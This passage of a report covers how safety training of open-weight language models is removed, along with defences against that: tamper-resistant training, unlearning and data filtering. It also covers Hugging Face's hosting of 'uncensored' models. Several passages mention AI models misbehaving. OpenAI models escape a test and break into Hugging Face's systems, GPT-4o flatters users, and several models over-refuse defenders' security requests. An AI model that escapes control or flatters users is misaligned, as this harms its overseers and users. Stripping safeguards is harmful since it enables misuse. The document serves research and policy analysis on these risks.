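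Christiano found a different argument against his work more compelling. Most methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

This dispute was about developing RLHF inside OpenAI, before ChatGPT. The open libraries became popular after ChatGPT, so they can't have caused its success or the first wave of investment. They did let more groups build a capable assistant, and Oliver was worried about the growing number of developers as well as the speed of progress. But most of the experiments on open models would have been much harder without these libraries.

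Christiano himself warned against "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wanted research to address important failures, for example by training models on tasks that people can't easily judge or by creating small-scale versions of dangerous behaviour to study. Wen and colleagues' work bears on the first example, and the emergent misalignment experiments come close to the second. Building a faster PPO trainer is neither kind of research, though researchers may use the trainer for either.

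## Llama models: undoing safety training and attempts to prevent it

The open weights that outside researchers use for alignment experiments also let anyone retrain a finished chat model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, the 70-billion-parameter version, for less than $200 on one GPU. By 2024 Volkov had done the same to Llama 3 in minutes for a few dollars.

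A company that runs a model on its own servers has other protections. It can screen requests and answers with separate filters, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that these protections fail once the weights are public, because users can switch off a filter and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Lasting safeguards for an open-weight model therefore have to be in the weights themselves.

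### Why safety training is shallow

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied what safety training changes inside a model. They started with a small model and an artificial language in which every input combines a task with an object. Similarly, in real requests, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb", so a model has to judge the combination. They first trained the model to follow all instructions, then taught it to refuse the harmful combinations using SFT, DPO or unlearning (training that makes unwanted answers less likely).

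Safety training changes each of the model's weight matrices from W to W + ΔW. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW was small and had almost no effect on harmless inputs. On harmful inputs, it added a signal that W could hardly produce by itself. This signal separated harmful inputs from harmless ones inside the model, and the model refused the harmful ones. To check this, the researchers used W + αΔW and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the separation and changed little in how the model handled harmless inputs. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) harder to trick.

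Safety training of this kind leaves the original abilities in the weights W and adds a small correction that takes effect when a request looks harmful. Further training can undo the safety training just by stopping this correction from working, without teaching the model anything about the harmful subject.

Jain and colleagues did not test that last step, because they attacked their models with misleading inputs, not retraining. They found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only by comparing Meta's base models with its chat models, which differ in much more than safety. In an earlier paper, from 2023, Jain and others addressed retraining more directly and described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that a little more training can revive. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data sometimes makes it refuse less, so people can weaken safeguards without meaning to.

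### The safety gap

Removing refusals matters more if the model knows something dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more by testing models with and without their safeguards. They would ideally have asked dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers, but no such test existed and publishing one would itself be risky. They used two separate measures instead and multiplied them:

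effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, whether or not the answer is right. The safety gap is the increase in accuracy multiplied by compliance when the safeguards are removed.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from mostly below 5% to up to 95%. If compliance rose from exactly 5% to 95% in both models, the gap in accuracy multiplied by compliance between the versions with and without safeguards would be about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also widened with size in Alibaba's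 Qwen2.5 family.

With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models, regardless of size. A developer who tested only the finished chat models would therefore conclude that the largest was about as safe as the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The product is a rough measure, because a model may know less about the dangerous subject than about the harmless questions that stand in for it. The product also leaves out the drop in the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions after retraining, which was typically 10 to 30 percentage points. The accuracy figures for small models are probably too high. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test, not far below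 the smallest Llama's 55%. The true gap may therefore grow faster with size than the measured one.

### What preference-tuning libraries added

Removing safety training doesn't require preference data, a reward model or reinforcement learning. Cheap removal appeared in the same few years as the libraries that spread preference fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that the libraries caused it. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, which had been public since 2021. The Safety Gap Toolkit has two ways of removing safeguards, one using ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the other using no training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, none of which was preference fine-tuning.

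LoRA would almost certainly have spread without TRL. Companies wanted models that could answer questions about their products, researchers wanted to adapt models to new tasks, and both needed to save memory. Some people have probably used TRL's supervised trainer to remove refusals, but general fine-tuning software does the same job. Removing Llama 2's refusals would have cost about the same if nobody had written an open PPO or DPO trainer, and Meta's decision to release the weights mattered far more than those trainers did.

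Preference-tuning libraries made a larger difference to people who started from a base model, which has no trained refusals to remove. They could use Zephyr's recipe, which included no safety data, to make a capable assistant that had never learned to refuse much. Even here the libraries were only part of the cause, because Zephyr got most of its chat score from supervised fine-tuning. Training on preference data can also weaken existing safeguards, as training on Chatbot Arena votes did with Tülu 2, but supervised fine-tuning does this faster. The tutorials and forums may have mattered too, by teaching thousands of people to fine-tune models of any kind, but nobody has measured how many of them went on to remove safeguards.

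The same libraries let small groups add safety training. The refusal data that made Tülu 3 much safer is public, and anyone can reuse it. DPO may be particularly suitable for this, because in Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, models trained with it separated harmful from harmless inputs more clearly than models trained with SFT and were harder to trick. Safety training protects users when the people running an assistant want it to be safe, even if it can't stop someone who downloads the weights from undoing it.

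Preference-tuning tools therefore probably helped more with adding safeguards than with removing them. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to remove safeguards, but developers teaching a model when to refuse benefit from showing it both a good and a bad answer to the same request.

### Training a model to resist tampering

According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. One approach is to train the model before release to keep its safeguards when others fine-tune it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of this kind.

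Ordinary safety training improves the model as it is now. TAR improves what the model will be after someone has attacked it. At each step, the developer simulates a short attack on a copy of the model and measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. If θ stands for the original weights, training minimises

average harm of attack(θ) + λ × damage to ordinary abilities,

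where λ sets how much the second term counts. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that the harm term is in practice a DPO loss, which is low if the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The preference data was Anthropic's public dataset, so a method and a dataset that had spread with preference fine-tuning became parts of a defence for open weights.

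A second defence, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous tests they considered. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, TAR among them. They could make all 21 unsafe, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores on a knowledge test dropped by at most 10%. Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known methods defeated both TAR and SEAM.

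Inventors usually test their own defences, which is part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues point out that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. A defence trained against simulated attacks may resist little beyond those attacks. TAR also has drawbacks for honest users. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it because it needs a lot of computing and is delicate to train, and because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

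### Removing a skill after training

A model that has lost a dangerous skill would be safer even without its refusals. In November 2026, Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection tested whether developers could remove one skill from a finished model (*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*). They wanted a method that developers could apply after a safety test had found a problem, and that would remove the skill, keep it from returning after retraining and leave related skills intact. None of the methods they tried did all three.

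Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl. Representation misdirection, a group of methods they tested, disrupts a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. After the deepest edits of this kind, models did much worse at completing sentences about geography. But when the researchers offered several answers and asked about each in turn, the models still gave the highest probability to the right one every time. The edits had hidden the facts without erasing them, and had damaged other abilities beyond the limits the researchers had set.

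Skills were also difficult to remove cleanly because they could decline suddenly. Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to remove its ability to write Perl, a programming language, while trying to preserve its ability to write Python and Bash. The model's Perl declined slowly at first, but then the share of working programs fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. A developer watching that run would have had almost no time to stop at the right point. In other runs, the model's Bash deteriorated before enough of its Perl had gone.

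Editing a single layer did less damage, and all five such runs stopped without measurable harm to the other languages. But the removal didn't last, as each model regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples.

Rounding made the result harder to measure than expected. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers but release 16-bit weights, and the conversion can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In the gentlest attempt to restore Perl, rounding cancelled 82% of the recovery, which a tester could easily mistake for a successful defence. The recovery from stronger retraining survived rounding almost unchanged.

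All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests involved knowledge of Perl rather than weapons. Dangerous work usually takes many steps, and Proud and Fram suggest that breaking the links between those steps might do less damage than erasing individual facts. For now, they conclude that a developer can't rely on removing knowledge after training to show that an open-weight model is safe.

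### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing refusals is much easier than adding knowledge that a model never had. A model trained to refuse a question already has the answer in its weights, and a little training is enough to make it give that answer. To add missing knowledge, someone has to find suitable texts, train the model on them for much longer, and know enough to check whether its answers are right. Users who lack that expertise are also the ones a knowledgeable model would help most.

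O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by removing texts related to biological threats before training began. The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list. This takes almost no computing and lets more than 91% of the documents through. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and decides which really concern the dangerous subject. Running it took 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skips the second stage and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the total, including a lot of harmless biology.

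The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored close to chance on the biology questions in a format that made guessing harder.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, uses LoRA to scramble a model's internal activity when it reads about a dangerous subject. It worked about as well as filtering until someone retrained the model. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

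Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. Lermen and colleagues had spent a similar amount on removing the refusals of a model ten times as large, so filtering clearly raised the price. The price was still not prohibitive, since a well-funded group could spend a thousand times as much. Casper went further in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports this only for attempts of the size the team made.

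Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Finding the right information still takes effort and some expertise, so a model that needs it supplied should be less useful to a beginner than one that learned the subject in training.

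The other drawback is that filtering training data has to happen before a base model exists. Someone with TRL and a rented GPU can add refusals to Llama, but can't remove documents from Meta's training data. Only the few organisations that train base models can therefore use the strongest known defence, and they have to choose it before they know exactly what the model will be able to do.

Results from other developers have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field and works poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. OpenAI did find that versions of gpt-oss it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it is uncertain how well such safeguards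 work against real attackers, according to the same report.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, such as finding flaws in code. The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering anyway for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters that it introduced in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

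Tests of the earlier Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes had shown why refusals were not enough. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws, according to the results published by NIST, the US standards agency. K3 was less capable than the best American models, reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while they reached step 28.5.

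Moonshot trained one version of K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material and one without. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

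The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from better general programming ability. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so filtering the new material could not erase what K3 had already learned. This makes it a weaker form of the method than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested. The scores also don't measure how quickly retraining would restore the missing skill.

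Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing limit. On its own test, the version without the cuts scored almost five points above DeepSeek's open model, and the released version scored almost five points below it.

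## Hugging Face as host of models with refusals removed

People who want an open-weight model without refusals usually no longer have to retrain one, because someone else has already done it and posted the result on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it for free. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model released in August 2026, at about $1,200, which only one person has to pay if they share the resulting weights.

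### "Uncensored" models in 2023

Many open chat models of spring 2023, including Vicuna, were trained on ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals too. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, began releasing "uncensored" versions. In *Uncensored Models*, he accepted that refusals were generally good, since they stop a model from explaining how to make bombs. But he objected that they came from one company whose reasons outsiders couldn't inspect, and that they spread American culture and a progressive political outlook to every model trained on ChatGPT's answers. He also thought refusals hindered creative and other legitimate work and took control away from users.

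Hartford then asked GPT-4 to argue against him and published the reply as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. Its objection was that he had told people not to misuse such models but had not addressed the risk that some would. Hartford saw merit on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later gave him a grant of undisclosed size, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

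The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA started in March 2023 for people who run language models on their own computers. Members compared new models, including uncensored ones, and helped each other get them working. It is unclear how much the forum helped spread altered models. Demand is better documented on Hugging Face itself, where volunteers compress other people's models to fit on home computers. One team takes requests in public and has about 3,000 discussion threads, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026).

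### From making to downloading

Tutorials lowered the skill needed to remove a model's refusals, and in late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program that does it automatically. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this used to take a senior data scientist and now takes only internet access and a $400 laptop.

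10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Weidmann's program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Publishers used the program to make just over half of the new models. The remaining models, around 155 a month, still well exceeded the old rate, though some of them may also have been made with the program, because many publishers don't say how they altered a model.

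Ease of use seems to have mattered more to software developers than the number of models available. On GitHub, new applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before Weidmann's program existed, as compressed models became easy to install. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 30% use Hartford's models. A commercial AI service commissioned a model from him, and volunteers made 73 compressed copies of it.

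### What the counts show

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models that the non-profit AI Forensics reported on the site that month.

Publishers tag their own models, so a tag doesn't prove that the refusals are gone. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested a selection of altered models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Searching by tag also misses altered models that don't have one. Nor do tags indicate how capable a model is. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' collection have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than the best open models.

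Copies inflate the totals as well. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, about 30% of which were irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 altered models in their original form and 8,164 compressed copies. Nobody checked the sorting, so these figures are also approximate.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. Most had fewer than that average, with only 8% above 10,000, while the ten most popular each had over 2.5 million. More recently, the security company ThreatDown reported 22 million downloads in 30 days for just over 6,000 tagged models.

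As with TRL, download counts don't show how many people use a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the platform's whole download history, notes that the public counts are less precise than Hugging Face's internal figures, which leave out duplicates.

### Hugging Face's policy and the October takedown

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. The version in force in October 2026 dates from April 2025, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can appeal. It can also act case by case against material that the policy doesn't list, but ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria for this.

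An altered model will help with an attack if asked, but also with a novel or a tax return. Whether it breaks the rules therefore depends largely on what its maker designed it for, which the publisher's own advertising often shows most clearly.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. The maker said this version refused 7.5% of harmful requests. The same account also advertised an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro, weeks after Moonshot introduced the original.

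Other publishers' models remained online although their descriptions also mentioned attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others. It had similarly deleted some models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities and left others up after journalists sent it links to them earlier, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

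Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the uncensored models they found as violating its policy. That figure probably overstates enforcement, because the flag they counted was "Not For All Audiences", which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a tag that can be added to a model's page to warn visitors about violent or sexual content. Models with this tag can still be downloaded.

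Takedowns also come too late for models that others have already copied. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. The company thinks acting against the accounts that make compressed copies would have more effect than acting against the original makers, because three of those accounts produced 52% of the copies. Weidmann is working to keep his program available if platforms begin removing altered models.

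### GLM-5.3 and paid access

Removing refusals became more dangerous with GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking than earlier open models. Its developer, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). It then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to alter the model and sell the result.

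*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release that April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor had solved none.

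Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request. The version without safeguards is therefore more convenient for an attacker, but the original was already easy to misuse.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison. However, twelve days earlier, a US government centre at NIST had also concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

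Few people could run GLM-5.3 at home, because its weights take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that a start-up was offering an altered GLM-5.3 in early September as a service for security testing and offensive hacking. The start-up aimed the service at developers frustrated by the caution of models such as Claude Fable 5, but still blocked text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

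Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen feared a grey market for companies that want models without safeguards.

### The arguments over hosting

Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to letting a few companies decide what is acceptable, and warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his further claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. The applications on GitHub offer little support for this claim. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools make up 16%, though researchers who use a model privately would not appear there.

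Security workers complain more specifically that models' safeguards hinder defensive work. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*, safeguards prevented the defenders from using leading American models to investigate, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the episode supported his view that unrestricted open models are vital for defence. Ng (2026) reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol similarly refused his team's security requests.

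These cases show that refusals can hinder honest work, but GLM-5.2 is an ordinary release from Z.ai. The defenders needed a capable model that would carry out their requests, not necessarily one with every refusal removed. OpenAI and Anthropic also let registered organisations use their strongest models for security work, though a team responding to an emergency may not yet have access.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves and that defenders benefit from unrestricted models, but he worries more about offering such models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release.

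Woodward's distinction matters less for small models now that altering them is automatic, but it still matters for a model like GLM-5.3, which is expensive to alter. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worries instead that some altered models cheerfully encourage violent plans and could draw an isolated person further into them.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the alterations possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to find a middle way that lets users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. Such a compromise would mostly address Hartford's complaint about imposed values, but probably not Weidmann's objection to a few companies setting the limits.

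### Evidence of harm

Altered models run on their users' own machines, so developers can't see what people ask them. Most of the public evidence of how they are used is anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls was told about Weidmann's program. Neither account shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

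GPT-5 classified 411 (25%) of the 1,643 applications 10a Labs studied as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or malware. This is evidence of what their makers intended, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Most of the applications are obscure, and all 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each. A counterterrorism benchmark described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no safeguards left in altered models, but it tested how the models respond to requests, so it doesn't measure actual harm either.

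Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a particular website. The disclosures are also weak evidence about altered models, since defenders search for flaws too and can use models with their safeguards intact.

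### Rules in the United States and the European Union

No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reports that the framework does not cover open models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI regulates companies that train very large models, so it would not normally apply to a hobbyist who alters one.

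The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who upload altered versions have no such duties, though the original developer still does. The EU has also moved towards banning apps that create fake nude images of people, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, but that concerns image tools.

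Using an altered model for hacking or fraud is a crime in both places. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to handle reports of illegal content, but a language model isn't illegal just because it never refuses requests. Whether such models stay online is therefore mostly up to Hugging Face, and will be up to Nvidia if its purchase of the company goes through.
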